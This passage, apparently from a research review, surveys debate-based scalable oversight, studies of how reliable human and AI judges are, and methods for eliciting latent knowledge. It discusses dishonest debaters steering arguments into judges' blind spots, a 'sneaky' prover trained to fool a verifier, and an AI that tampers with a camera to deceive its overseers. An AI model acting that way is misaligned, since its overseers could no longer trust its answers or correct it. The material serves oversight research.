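Newer experiments have done little to show how common the problem is. In comments on *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), Irving wrote that the follow-up experiments had been too weak to detect it. He also told 80,000 Hours that models can reason back and forth for only a couple of turns before their accuracy drops sharply, whereas people can debate for hours. So the good results from short debates between models provide almost no evidence about obfuscated arguments. Barnes, also commenting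 on *Prover-Estimator Debate*, wanted experiments with well-trained judges that test whether debate gets the right answer "with very high reliability", rather than whether it beats some baseline by a statistically significant margin. Barnes's standard is much closer to what Bowman wanted.

### Debaters that can write out the whole argument

In 2023, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras dropped the assumption that the honest side has unlimited computing power. Their *doubly-efficient debate* applies to questions that a procedure of *T* steps could answer, where a person could judge each step. The honest debater can win with computation roughly proportional to *T* log *T*, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements stays constant however large *T* gets, and the result holds even if those judgements are somewhat random.

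This works for the drug calculation, where *T* is 1,000 and *T* log<sub>2</sub> *T* is about 10,000. It doesn't help when *T* is so large that the model couldn't carry out the procedure either, and those are the cases where people most want a model's help. For example, a model might recognise a promising molecule in a second, through something like intuition, but be unable to work through the trillions of small checks that would lead a person to the same conclusion.

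### Putting probabilities on the parts

Prover-estimator debate tries to cover such cases by no longer requiring anyone to find the mistake. As Brown-Cohen and Irving explain it, the two models have different jobs:

1. The prover breaks its claim into subclaims.
2. The estimator gives a probability that each subclaim is true.
3. The prover picks one subclaim and says whether the estimator's probability for it is too high, too low or correct.
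4. That subclaim becomes the new claim, and they repeat the process.

In each round, a judge checks whether the estimator's new probabilities are consistent with its previous one. If they aren't, and the prover correctly predicted the direction of the error, the prover earns a reward. If the prover predicted an error in the wrong direction, or one that wasn't there, it loses the same amount. In the last round, the judge decides whether the remaining claim is true. The estimator's reward is always the negative of the prover's.

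In the prime number example, neither the estimator nor the prover can determine which of the 1,000 ranges contains the factor. The estimator can spread its probability over all the ranges, and the prover can't tell which estimates are too high and which are too low. The prover's predictions are therefore no better than coin flips, so lying earns it about zero on average. Brown-Cohen and Irving report a proof that the estimator can always find such probabilities efficiently.

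An honest prover scores above zero against an estimator that lies. The estimator starts with a false probability for the main claim, so it must either switch to honest probabilities at some point or contradict the judge at the end. The honest prover bets on that inconsistency. The reward in round *k* is proportional to *r<sup>k</sup>*, where *r* is greater than 2, so that this bet outweighs all the earlier rounds combined. With *r* = 3, the fourth round is worth 81, and the first three together are worth 3 + 9 + 27 = 39.

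All this requires arguments that are *stable*, meaning that small errors in the probabilities of the subclaims don't change the conclusion. A chain of 1,000 steps that must all be right is very unstable. If the steps are independent, the whole chain has a 90% chance of being right when each step is 99.99% likely to be right, but only a 0.004% chance when each is 99% likely. A dishonest estimator could therefore make a good argument look almost certainly wrong by lowering the probability of each step by less than one percentage point, which is hard to catch.

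Independent evidence is much less sensitive to small errors. If five independent studies are each 90% likely to be right, and a claim holds when at least three of them are, the claim has about a 99% chance of holding. Being slightly wrong about the 90% barely changes that result. Brown-Cohen and Irving report that enough independent evidence always makes a stable argument possible. But the studies have to be independent, unlike the guru and followers in Goldman's example, and a judge has to be able to tell whether they are.

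Stability has another drawback. If the argument tolerates errors of up to ε in its probabilities, *r* must be at least 1/ε. With a tolerance of five percentage points, *r* is at least 20, and the tenth round counts at least 20<sup>9</sup>, or about 500 billion, times as much as the first. Training a model on such rewards seems impractical. Brown-Cohen and Irving say the protocol as written may be too restrictive for practical training. The first attempt to train language models with it, on multiple-choice questions about long texts, failed. The researchers who ran it attributed the failure to a mismatch between the theory's guarantees and the way models learn, not only to a lack of scale.

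The formal results also assume that the estimator has all the information the prover has. A commenter asked what happens if the prover can locate the flaw but the estimator can't. Irving replied that the two should be the same or similar models, and that the estimator should have access to the prover's thoughts or context. The guarantee fails if the prover is much stronger than the estimator.

Barnes admired the technical work but thought it shouldn't much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. The protocol doesn't solve the examples from 2020, because arguments in which errors accumulate, including any proof that needs every step to be correct, aren't stable. Barnes also called the title *Avoiding Obfuscation* a bit misleading. Irving agreed with these comments. The protocol is still valuable because a dishonest prover gains nothing by making an unstable argument.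 The method then fails to reach an answer instead of reaching a false one, a trade-off Bowman would accept.

### Throwing out fragile arguments

In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) found a simpler protocol for the same class of questions. One debater splits its claim into subclaims and says which are true. The opponent then either picks a subclaim to dispute or shows that the conclusion is too sensitive to errors in the subclaims, which wins the debate immediately.

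Their example is a claim that holds if most of the published papers on a subject support it. A debater says that two-thirds of the papers do. If the claim is actually false, at most half of them do, so the debater must be lying about at least a sixth of all the papers. An opponent that picks at random from the supposedly supportive papers will hit a lie with a probability of at least

$$\frac{1/6}{2/3} = \frac{1}{4}$$

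If the debater says 50 of 99 papers support the claim, a single lie could change which side has the majority. The opponent would have to check all 50, so it can object that the argument is too fragile.

Li and colleagues measure this fragility with a number ρ, the fractional block sensitivity. In the two-thirds example ρ is 4, which matches the one-in-four chance of catching a lie. If the debaters go through *d* levels of subclaims, the chance of catching a lie in one run is at least 1/ρ<sup>*d*</sup>, and repeating the debate raises it. With 99 subclaims under each claim and three levels, the bottom level has 970,299 claims. An opponent that follows the recipe has at least a 1 in 64 chance of exposing the lie in each run, and a 99% chance over 293 runs.

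Splitting a long chain into smaller pieces doesn't make a flaw in it easier to find. The debater could split 1,000 steps in half, then split each half again, down to single steps. Each split looks harmless, with a ρ of only 2, because just two things have to be true. But this takes ten levels of splitting, and the factors multiply to 2<sup>10</sup>, or 1,024. An opponent that doesn't know where the flaw is will find it about once in a thousand runs, as often as if it picked a step at random.

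No protocol can fix this without new assumptions. Li and colleagues proved that any protocol for these questions needs at least about ρ<sup>*d*</sup> queries if it treats human judgement as a black box, meaning that it uses people's verdicts but no knowledge of how they reach them. All earlier theory of debate treats judgement this way. The result strongly suggests looking for protocols that rely on regularities in human judgement, but it doesn't identify those regularities.

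The protocol from Li and colleagues also gives stronger guarantees than prover-estimator debate. Honesty is each side's best strategy whatever the other does, which should make training more stable. In prover-estimator debate, the estimator's best strategy depends on what the prover does, in ways that could be complicated. The guarantee from Li and colleagues also holds for each question separately, while prover-estimator debate guarantees honesty only on all but a small share of questions, so a deceptive model could confine its lies to the questions that matter.

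### Doing without a truthful model

Every protocol so far assumes that one model argues for the truth. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* removes that assumption by returning a model to the exact state it was in a moment earlier, which people cannot do with a human witness.

Suppose a calculation depends on people's answers to a million small questions. The model writes a list of supposed answers and derives a result from them. The judge can't read the whole list, so the judge spot-checks some entries. If the judge asked for one entry after another, a dishonest model could make up each entry to fit its previous replies. To prevent this, the judge saves the model's state as soon as the list is complete, asks about one entry, then restores the saved state before asking about another. The model can't adapt its answer to the earlier question because it has no memory of it. Other mathematical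 checks confirm that the result follows from the list.

Spot checks work only if the calculation is *robust*, which means that changing up to some fraction ε of the answers leaves the result the same. To get a false result past the judge, a model then has to falsify more than that fraction of the list. If ε is 5%, about 90 random checks will catch at least one false entry 99% of the time:

$$1 - 0.95^{90} \approx 0.99$$

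In a small demonstration, the researchers replaced the human judge with a simple program that recognises handwritten digits. The largest calculation contained 67 million of the program's verdicts, and checking the result took a median of about 76 queries. Redoing the calculation was quicker than checking it when there were fewer than about seven million verdicts. At the largest size, checking took an eighth as long as redoing the calculation.

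Some requirement like robustness is necessary, because earlier results show that without a truthful model, nobody can efficiently verify every calculation that relies on black-box judgements. But it makes chains of reasoning a problem again. If one false step in 1,000 can change the result, ε is below 0.1%, and the judge would need about 3,000 random checks to have a 95% chance of finding that step, which would take longer than reading the whole argument.

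In practice, someone also has to lay out the entire calculation in advance, and the judge has to read its description once, although the same description then serves for many different inputs. The method suits a fixed procedure, such as checking company records against a list of laws, better than an open-ended question about a new disease. The guarantee also fails if the model can leave itself notes somewhere that the judge doesn't rewind, and an AI agent with internet access has many places to leave them.

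### Do real questions have sturdy arguments?

These newer methods work well when an argument rests on many pieces of evidence, none of which matters much by itself. Nobody knows how many important questions have arguments like this, so it is unclear how useful the methods are.

A dozen independent experiments might support the claim that a molecule is toxic, and the claim would survive if two of them turned out to be wrong. The claim that a molecule will cure a disease depends on four other claims all being true: the molecule reaches the right tissue, it binds to the right protein, it does no serious harm, and the protein is a cause of the disease. Each of the four might still have strong evidence behind it. People can manage an argument that depends on four claims in this way, but not one that depends on 1,000.

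Barnes thinks it plausible that obfuscated arguments are rare in practice. They may be hard to construct on most subjects, and the honest debaters in the OpenAI experiments may have used poor tactics when they could have relied more on independent lines of evidence. But counterexamples are easy to find. Christiano gives the example of a model that has learned to translate a language without ever seeing a translation. It may infer a word's meaning from faint patterns across a vast number of sentences, and be unable to give a person a short argument for that meaning.

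Another hope is a protocol that can determine whether the debaters would notice a flaw in an argument if there were one. Mathematicians often see quickly that a proposed lemma is false because they have concepts that let them judge it as a whole. If debaters understand an argument in this way, the judge could trust it even if it is long and fragile, but not if they understand it no better than everyone else. No protocol can yet distinguish these cases in general, and Barnes points out that even one that could would leave out anything models have learned but cannot support with an argument people could understand.

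Jacob Pfau, another debate researcher, takes a more practical view in the same discussion. Pfau thinks models already carry over much of what they learn on checkable questions to looser ones, so what matters is how many resources it would take to make this more reliable by training with debate. Pfau suggests testing whether sturdy arguments exist with questions such as "Does this textbook use theorem Y to prove theorem X?", where the debaters can see the proof and the judge can't. A dishonest debater could offer a different but correct proof, so the honest one would have to argue about which proof a textbook would naturally use. It is unclear what would count as independent evidence on that question.

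### Yudkowsky and Irving

Irving, who has worked on this problem for longer than almost anyone, told 80,000 Hours, "We don't have a good solution to this problem." He added that it threatens any method in which models help to supervise models, not just debate. He sees no proof, even in a toy setting, that any method now in use would keep working as models become far more capable than people.

Irving's worry about continuing anyway comes partly from the board game Go. A program that trains only against an opponent of fixed strength learns to exploit that opponent's weaknesses, and then loses badly to a strong player. A model that trains against a judge of fixed strength could fail in the same way, by exploiting the judge's weaknesses. Still, he thinks researchers can address the problem in advance, because mathematics lets them study systems that don't exist yet and small experiments can reproduce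 a particular obstacle before it appears in a powerful model. He also thinks the outcome could be good if models are close enough to good behaviour when they start supervising their successors, since each generation might then bring the next one closer to it.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about the dangers of advanced AI for more than two decades, is far more pessimistic. gustaf's *Transcript* (2026) records a 90-minute debate between him and Irving at the ILIAD III conference in August 2026. They began by taking turns stating a belief while the other raised a hand to show how strongly he disagreed. Yudkowsky said he expected "superalignment", the task of aligning AI much smarter than people, to be "beyond the reach of current human institutions or their close neighbors", and Irving signalled strong disagreement.

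A claim like Yudkowsky's is about institutions, so no theorem about debate could refute it. Even if someone invented a protocol that works, companies might not use it. Irving lends this some support. He told 80,000 Hours that the alignment methods that work may be slower and more expensive than the ones that don't, perhaps by a factor of two to ten, and that companies racing each other would struggle to accept that. He also thinks the most likely date for superintelligence is only two or three years away.

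Irving's answer is to gain time. He thinks AI development should already have slowed down, and that even a little government pressure could make the more demanding methods practical. He estimates that fewer than ten people would have to agree.

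## How reliable are the people who judge?

Every protocol that splits up a long argument ends with a person judging one small piece of it. If people always misjudge certain kinds of pieces, a dishonest debater can steer the argument towards those pieces.

An audience member raised the concern, in the discussion of Bowman's talk, that if human judgement has blind spots, the debater with the wrong answer does best by finding them and hiding its mistakes there. Training models to debate would then teach them to exploit real people.

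Bowman replied that debate wasn't meant to be a product for the general public, so it might need only a small group of very heavily trained judges. Bowman also suspected that a careful judge can unlearn any fallacy. Someone points out the flaw where it comes up, and the judge falls for it and loses a few more times before learning not to. But if judges still fall for some fallacies after all this, Bowman said, "then none of this works", and nobody should rely on debate. Bowman thought that flaws this deep would probably undermine science and democracy too.

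Science works despite scientists' biases, but scientists don't usually face an opponent trained on thousands of their judgements. Bowman admitted there was little evidence either way, because the question seems to fall between established fields. In *AI alignment is a human problem*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues likewise call the human judgements that alignment training depends on "strikingly under-examined".

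### Why a low error rate isn't enough

Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, proposed measuring the quality of a debate design by the accuracy of its most persuasive answer. By that measure, a judge who would reject 99 out of 100 false answers could still be a bad judge of debates, because the one false answer the judge would accept could be the one that wins.

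UK AISI's *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, makes a related point about the questions that reach the judge. Let *H*(*x*) be the judge's answer to question *x*, and let *μ* be some distribution of questions, such as the ones people normally get. We might be willing to assume that

$$\Pr_{x \sim \mu}\big[H(x)\text{ is wrong}\big] \le \varepsilon$$

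for some small *ε*, say 1%. But the debaters decide which small questions the judge sees. If trained debaters steer half of their debates into that bad 1%, the judge will be wrong half the time, even though the assumption is true.

The proposed remedy is to let the opponent of a claim overrule the judge on up to a fraction *ε* of questions and substitute any answer. A claim then wins only if its argument survives the worst set of errors of that size. This again requires sturdy arguments, and the requirement is harsh. A commenter pointed out that the questions relevant to any one argument may be a tiny fraction of all possible questions, so the opponent could overrule the judge on all of them. Even a dozen independent experiments showing that a molecule is toxic would not protect that claim if all twelve fit inside the 1% that the opponent can overrule.

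In another comment, a reader asked how anyone could measure *ε* on questions without known answers. One suggestion in reply was to compare the judge with larger teams of experts who take more time. Another was to raise *ε* until the method stops making progress and then lower it a little, which would make the safety margin about as large as the method can tolerate.

### Judges who start with the wrong belief

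Carro and colleagues tested whether a debate can correct people who are already mistaken. They wrote 100 pairs of statements about ten scientific and technological topics, such as nuclear fusion and supersonic aircraft, and kept the results of 507 people. Each person first said which of two general statements about a topic was true, which sorted the judges by whether their general belief was right or wrong. The judges then chose between two more specific statements, read a debate or questioned a single consultant, and chose again.

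| | People | Right before | Right after | Average confidence, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate, everyone | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% | 58 → 68 |
| Debate, right general belief | 47 | 61.7% | 70.2% | 55 → 66 |
| Debate, wrong general belief | 45 | 20.0% | 44.4% | 61 → 70 |
| Consultancy, everyone | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% | 57 → 73 |

About 21% of the people who read a debate switched from the wrong answer to the right one, and only 4% switched the other way. Consultancy made people much more confident but no more accurate. This is a good result for debate, though the improvement is more impressive than the final accuracy. The debate group happened to start about ten points lower in accuracy, so it had more room to improve. The two groups finished only nine points apart, a difference that could easily be chance with so few people.

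A final accuracy of 57.6% is also low for debates like these. In one, the statements were about US policy on supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s. The debater with the false statement had to argue as if nobody had ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft, and its opponent brought up Concorde. But the participants weren't allowed to look anything up, so they had to weigh one model's claim against the other's. Bowman's judges could have checked that Concorde existed.

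The people with the wrong general belief improved the most, but most of them still chose the false statement after the debate. Their result matters more than the average result for the worry about blind spots, because a debater arguing for something false would do well to pick a claim that its judge already half believes.

Many people have firm opinions about COVID-19. For *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 34 judges with mainstream views on it and 34 who were sceptics. Two copies of GPT-4o debated claims that experts had checked against scientific papers, such as how well homemade masks work. The judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% over 448 debates, but fell from 61.4% to 60.0% over 448 consultancies.

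Debate helped both groups by about seven points. Consultancy helped the sceptics by five points, but people with mainstream views got worse by more than seven. When a judge started with the right answer and the consultant argued against it, the judge gave it up about half of the time.

The judges were still overconfident after a debate, especially when they reported more than 80% confidence. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared gap between someone's confidence and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong). A perfect judge scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. The judges scored 0.231 after debates, slightly better than always saying 50%, and 0.335 after consultancies, which is worse.

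These two experiments suggest that debate can move mistaken people towards the truth on average. They provide less evidence about whether debaters can exploit judges, because nobody had trained the debaters on what persuades these judges.

### Winning without better evidence

Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, came closer to that by building persuasive tricks into the debates. They used four detective stories with known culprits. In each debate, one model accused the culprit and another accused an innocent suspect, and both had to stick to the facts of the story. The researchers then rewrote the speeches of one side, sometimes the true one and sometimes the false one, using one of four rhetorical techniques that exploit known weaknesses in human judgement. This gave them 68 debates in all. Each of 369 people read one debate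 and named the guilty party.

The techniques moved verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). If readers would otherwise split evenly, that side would win about 59% of the verdicts. The estimates for the four techniques ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was statistically significant on its own, so the study can't show which of them work.

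Speaking first seemed to be an even bigger advantage. People chose correctly 63% of the time when the true side opened the debate and 41% when it spoke second. However, the speaking order was the same in every version of a story, and the true side went first in only two of the four stories, so the gap may exist just because those two were easier.

Either way, only about half of the verdicts were right, so these readers had found little in the evidence to base a verdict on. The researchers had picked the innocent suspect whom earlier readers were most inclined to blame. People who are close to guessing are probably easier to sway than people who have found a decisive clue. Readers who cited physical evidence to explain their verdict were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% of the time for the others.

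Only 30% of readers correctly identified which side had been slanted. They chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. The gap could mean that people can learn to resist a trick once they see it, as Bowman hopes. But Liu and colleagues asked about the slant only after the verdict, so the gap could also arise because people are quicker to notice tricks on the side they have just voted against.

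Two features of the design make it hard to say what the 8.6 points mean for debate as Bowman described it. The researchers kept a rewritten debate only if it had already swayed at least one of six AI judges and pushed none of them the other way, so they selected tricks that worked. They also rewrote one side's speeches without changing the other's, so the opponent never responded to the trick, although Bowman's reply depends on somebody pointing out the flaw.

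It also matters whether both sides can use a technique. These techniques helped whichever side used them, and two copies of the same model could both use them. The advantages might then roughly cancel out, though the debate would be full of rhetoric. Liu and colleagues didn't test debates in which both sides used them. A bias in the judge that helps only the false answer would be more dangerous, because an honest debater can't use it. For example, a true claim might sound absurd to almost everyone, including the judge. The judges in Carro and colleagues' study who began with the wrong general belief were in roughly that position.

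### Would a jury do better?

One possible remedy for unreliable single judges is to combine the verdicts of several. After their experiment, Carro and colleagues sorted people who had read the same debate into 72 groups of three. The majority verdict after the debate was right in 62.5% of the groups. When votes were weighted in proportion to each person's confidence, 65.3% of the groups were right, a difference of two groups. This was the best result for human judges in the study.

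Voting itself did only a small part of the work. If each of three judges is right with probability *p*, independently of the others, the majority is right with probability

$$p^3 + 3p^2(1-p)$$

In the three experiments that supplied the judges, 58.6% of people were right after the debate. With that figure, the formula gives 62.8%, almost exactly what the groups achieved, so a majority vote added about four points to individual accuracy after the debate.

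According to Condorcet's jury theorem, adding more independent judges pushes the majority's accuracy towards 100%, provided that each is right more than half of the time. If each is right less than half of the time, the majority's accuracy falls towards zero:

| Chance that each judge is right | Jury of 3 | Jury of 11 | Jury of 101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 65% | 75% | 98% |
| 40% | 35% | 25% | 2% |

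A blind spot is a kind of question that most people get wrong, so it belongs in the second row. On these questions, a jury makes errors more likely and also makes the wrong verdict look more trustworthy. The experiment showed a small increase in errors. Groups in which most members had started with the wrong general belief were right only 41.7% of the time by majority vote, slightly less often than the individuals with that belief in the table above.

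*Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (Voudouris, Witte and Akata, 2026), a theoretical paper cited by Carro and colleagues, argues that systematic errors by judges could let dishonest debaters win, and that diverse juries could reduce the risk. A larger jury shouldn't help if its members share the same bias, so diversity here has to mean that they make different mistakes. Jurors from ten different professions are still a poor safeguard against a fallacy that they all find convincing.

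Letting judges discuss the debate didn't help either. In groups of two to four who talked for up to ten minutes, accuracy was 63.0% before and 62.2% after, while average confidence rose from 66 to 71. Someone who kept only the high-confidence verdicts would have kept more wrong ones after the discussion than before.

The reliability of AI judges also matters, because Kenton and colleagues used one for debate training. Carro and colleagues tested eight AI judges, all weaker than the debaters and most now old. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from 84.8% to 90.4%. It didn't significantly change the accuracy of three other commercial models, and it made Claude Sonnet 4 somewhat less accurate. The accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%, which is about the same as guessing.

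The researchers also instructed models to hold a right or wrong belief about the topic. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge, debate tended to strengthen the judge's assigned belief. Accuracy went from 91.4% to 93.4% with the right belief and from 13.1% to 8.1% with the wrong one. Neither change was significant, and a model told to play a sceptic may just have kept playing the role.

Panels of AI judges have a more basic problem, which is that copies of one model make the same mistakes. *SLMJury* (2026) gives a formula for how much the error of a panel of *K* judges varies when their errors have a correlation of *ρ*. It implies that the panel is worth only this many independent judges:

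$$\frac{K}{1 + (K-1)\rho}$$

*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) measured correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 between judges in panels made from copies of a Qwen3 model. At a correlation of 0.95, seven judges provide about as much information as 1.04 independent judges. Mixing different models helps less than one might hope, because the best ones share most of their mistakes. In *SLMJury*, the best of ten three-model juries was right 89.61% of the time, compared with 89.55% for the best single judge.

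Diversity did matter when the AI judges discussed their verdicts. In panels of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4, outvoted judges gave in 16.5% of the time when they were right and only 8.6% of the time when they were wrong. In panels of different models, they gave in 11.1% of the time when they were right and 27.8% when they were wrong. The judges in the mixed panels also had different personas, so it isn't clear whether the models or the personas caused the reversal. No one has run the equivalent test with human judges chosen to make different mistakes.

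### How to test Bowman's reply

Bowman's claim is about judges who have lost many debates and been told each time what went wrong. Carro and colleagues and Liu and colleagues instead recruited members of the public online, gave them brief instructions, and had each of them judge one debate. Neither the low scores nor the gains from debate in these studies test Bowman's claim.

The little evidence about more experienced judges is not very encouraging. The students who judged debates for several months still made confident mistakes. Liu and colleagues cite research showing that trained court judges have several of the usual biases. But court judges seldom learn that a verdict was wrong, while Bowman's judges would learn of every mistake during training.

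*Is justice blind or myopic?* (Pantazi, Klein and Kissine, 2020) describes earlier findings that people tend to believe what they are told even when someone has clearly labelled it false. This tendency would be especially bad for debate if it lasted. An honest debater relies mainly on exposing lies, which would be much less effective if a lie kept influencing the judge after its exposure. An experiment could test whether months of feedback would correct the tendency.

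Such an experiment might work as follows:

1. Recruit 30 judges and give them several months of debates on questions with known answers. After each debate, half of the judges learn which side was right and see exactly where the losing argument went wrong. The others get the same amount of practice without the answers.
2. Train the debaters to win against these particular judges, and keep training them as the judges improve. This would need an AI imitation of the judges, with regular checks against the real ones. Each debater must be free to respond to the other's tricks.
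3. Sort the judges' mistakes by the kind of argument that fooled them, and track each kind separately.
4. Move the judges to a subject they haven't practised on. Bowman's plan needs this step, because the judges would train where people can check the answers and then work where nobody can.

If Bowman's reply is right, every kind of mistake should become rare among judges who get feedback. If the rate of one kind levels off at, say, 20%, however often judges lose because of it, debaters can exploit that mistake even if the judges' overall accuracy is excellent.

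Training the debaters is expensive, but the experiment would be misleading without it. Suppose judges have a blind spot for a kind of argument that comes up in 2% of ordinary debates. A test of 300 ordinary debates would contain about six examples. Even if the judges got all six right, their error rate on such arguments could still be as high as 39%. Showing that it is below 1% takes about 300 correct verdicts in a row on such arguments. Testing ten kinds of argument this way would take about 3,000 debates, or 100 for each judge, which is a lot of work but not unreasonable.

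The same verdicts could help answer several questions in UK AISI's *Cognitive Science* research agenda, such as whether pooling judges' verdicts or giving more weight to confident ones helps. Researchers could do both with verdicts they have already collected, as Carro and colleagues did. They would need a separate comparison to test whether judges do better with more time to reflect.

Even a well-run version could only find blind spots that somebody has already overcome, because a mistake everyone shares will also be in the answer key.

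## Can truthful answers be obtained without a debate?

Debate needs two models that both try to win and a judge whose mistakes neither of them can exploit. Researchers have also tried to get reliable answers from a single model by making its answers easier for a person to check, looking inside it for what it represents as true, and training it to be honest.

### Making one answer easier to check

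*Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) describes two early attempts by William Saunders and colleagues to help people check arguments. In the 2020 attempt, each judge saw a single step of an argument. The judges could flag some invalid arguments, but their verdicts on individual steps varied widely and the combined verdict was unreliable. In the 2022 attempt, models wrote critiques of an answer, which helped people find flaws they would otherwise have missed. The critics in the 2026 debate experiments do much the same job, but are rewarded for winning.

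*Prover-verifier games* change how a model writes its answers. A weaker model, the verifier, learns from problems with known answers to tell correct solutions from wrong ones. Training rewards a stronger model, the prover, for correct solutions that the verifier accepts. Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI tried this in 2024 with school maths problems. They also trained a "sneaky" prover to write wrong solutions that fooled the verifier, to give the verifier practice at catching them. The training made the helpful prover's solutions easier to check for people with little time, but it also made the sneaky prover's mistakes harder for them to catch.

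The verifier needs an answer key, so this training has to use questions people can already answer. The model could still learn to write clearly about harder questions, but that clarity would give people a reason to believe a new answer only if they could follow the argument themselves.

### Questioning a single model

People often ask a model to explain an answer they doubt. Zhang and colleagues cite research in which such explanations made fact-checkers faster but also led them to accept convincingly wrong answers. In the protocol they propose, a person therefore accepts a claim only after it has passed enough checks, never on the basis of an explanation alone. Each check has a known chance of exposing a false claim, whatever the model replies.

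Suppose a model tells a conference organiser that a schedule has no conflicts. The schedule has to meet *J* requirements, such as that a speaker is free at a certain time, and the organiser can compare each one with fixed records. If there is a conflict, checking one requirement at random exposes it with a probability of at least 1/*J*. After *n* random checks, the chance that a false claim has survived is at most

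$$\left(1 - \frac{1}{J}\right)^{n}$$

With 100 requirements and a single conflict, it takes 299 random checks to bring the chance of missing the conflict below 5%, so the organiser would do better to check all 100 once. Random checks save work only when a false claim is likely to fail each one.

Some mathematical answers can be checked with far less work than it takes to compute them. Suppose a model says that multiplying two large tables of numbers, *A* and *B*, gives the table *C*. A checker can pick a random column *x* of zeros and ones and compare *A*(*Bx*) with *Cx*. If *C* is wrong, the two differ at least half the time, so a wrong answer passes five checks, each with a new random column, at most 1 time in 32. For tables with 1,000 rows and columns, one check takes about three million steps, while ordinary multiplication takes about a billion.

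People also make mistakes when they check. A single failed check rejects the claim, so each extra check adds another chance of rejecting a true claim. If the model answers adequately and the person checks correctly in 99% of rounds, and the rounds are independent, a true claim passes 5 rounds 95% of the time, 50 rounds 61% of the time and 299 rounds 5% of the time. Zhang and colleagues work out which lengths of review keep the risks of accepting a false claim and rejecting a true one low enough. In their multiplication example, five random checks meet both targets and doing the whole multiplication with the same effort does not, but they had to assume how tiring each task would be for a person.

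In their experiments, which used no people, one model questioned another about its answers to GPQA Diamond and Humanity's Last Exam. The answers that survived without revision were more accurate than the rest for some pairs of models but not for others. However, when the researchers told the answering model to defend wrong answers, the questioner rejected most of them.

Where a good check exists, this method gives very strong reason to believe an answer, whether or not the model is honest. But the user has to know how often a false claim would pass the check. Nobody knows this for the claim that a molecule will cure a disease, because no list of questions has a known chance of exposing a fact that everyone has missed.

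### The diamond and the camera

Even when people can't check an answer, the model may represent the truth internally, and they may be able to extract it. How to do so is the problem of *eliciting latent knowledge*. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) explain it in their paper of the same name with the story of an AI that guards a diamond in a vault.

The AI considers plans too complicated for people to follow and predicts what the vault's camera would show after each one. People then choose the plan whose video looks best. One plan tampers with the camera so that the video looks perfect even though the diamond is gone. To predict that video correctly, the AI must in some sense have taken the tampering into account. People would be safe if they could ask the AI whether the diamond was still there and get an honest answer.

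The obvious method is to attach a *reporter*, a second output that uses the AI's internal workings to answer questions. Developers train it on simple cases where people are sure of the answer and hope that it stays honest on hard ones, which would require *easy-to-hard generalisation*.

Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that could come out of this training. The *direct translator* takes what the AI has worked out about the vault and puts it into human terms. The *human simulator* works out what a person would believe after watching the video. This is how each would answer "Is the diamond still there?":

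| Case | Person's answer | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond is safe, in plain view | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A robber takes it in plain view | No | No | No |
| A robber takes it, but the person misreads the video | Yes | No | Yes |
| A robber swaps it for a perfect fake | Yes | No | Yes |

Both reporters earn full marks on the first two cases, so training does not favor the honest one. If the training set includes even a few cases like the misread video, the simulator scores higher because it copies the person's mistake. The important difference between the reporters appears only with the perfect fake, when nobody can tell which one they have. The simulator is the same kind of model as one that says whatever a well-informed person would accept, and no test on checkable questions can expose such a model.

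More cameras would help for a while, but Christiano and colleagues didn't want to depend on them, because the AI would still be searching for plans that fooled the cameras. In 2021 they were optimistic that within a year they would either make significant progress towards a solution or understand clearly why the problem was hard.

Part of the explanation for the difficulty came in a 2026 proof. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, consider a model that learns to judge whether computer code is correct from an engineer's labels. They proved two results about a model capable enough to do as well as possible in training and on new kinds of cases:

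- If the engineer makes mistakes in training that follow a learnable pattern, the model will simulate the engineer.
- If the engineer makes no mistakes in training but would make some on later, subtler code, the model may still simulate the engineer.

The second result establishes only a possibility, and the proof doesn't show how likely it is. The proof also assumes that training doesn't favour one model over another that performs equally well. Real training might favour the honest model, and Christiano and colleagues looked for ways to make that more likely. But the assumption that the developers and the model share the same concepts is optimistic. If a model understood chemistry through concepts no chemist has, there might be no honest answer it could give in a chemist's terms.

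### Looking for truth by its consistency

Training on human labels encourages a model to predict what people would say is true rather than report what is true. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) tried to do without those labels in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*. They started from the logical rule that a statement and its negation can't both be true, and one of them must be.

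The method has four steps:

1. Take a yes-or-no question and write it out twice, once with the answer "Yes" (*x*<sup>+</sup>) and once with "No" (*x*<sup>−</sup>).
2. Run the model on both versions and record its internal activity.
3. Subtract the average activity for all the "Yes" versions from each "Yes" version, and do the same for "No", so that the method can't simply pick up which word came last.
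4. Look for a pattern in the activity that assigns each version a probability *p* of being true and makes the following quantity as small as possible:

$$L = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(\big[p(x_i^+) - (1 - p(x_i^-))\big]^2 + \min\{p(x_i^+),\,p(x_i^-)\}^2\Big)$$

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. Answering 50% to everything would also make it zero, so the second term penalises that. With probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5, the terms are 0 and 0.25. With 0.9 and 0.1, they are 0 and 0.01, which is much better. With 0.9 for both, which is contradictory, they are 0.64 and 0.81.

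The method does not need a person who knows the answers. In a companion post on how it fits into wider alignment work, Burns hoped that such methods might recover superhuman beliefs from a model.

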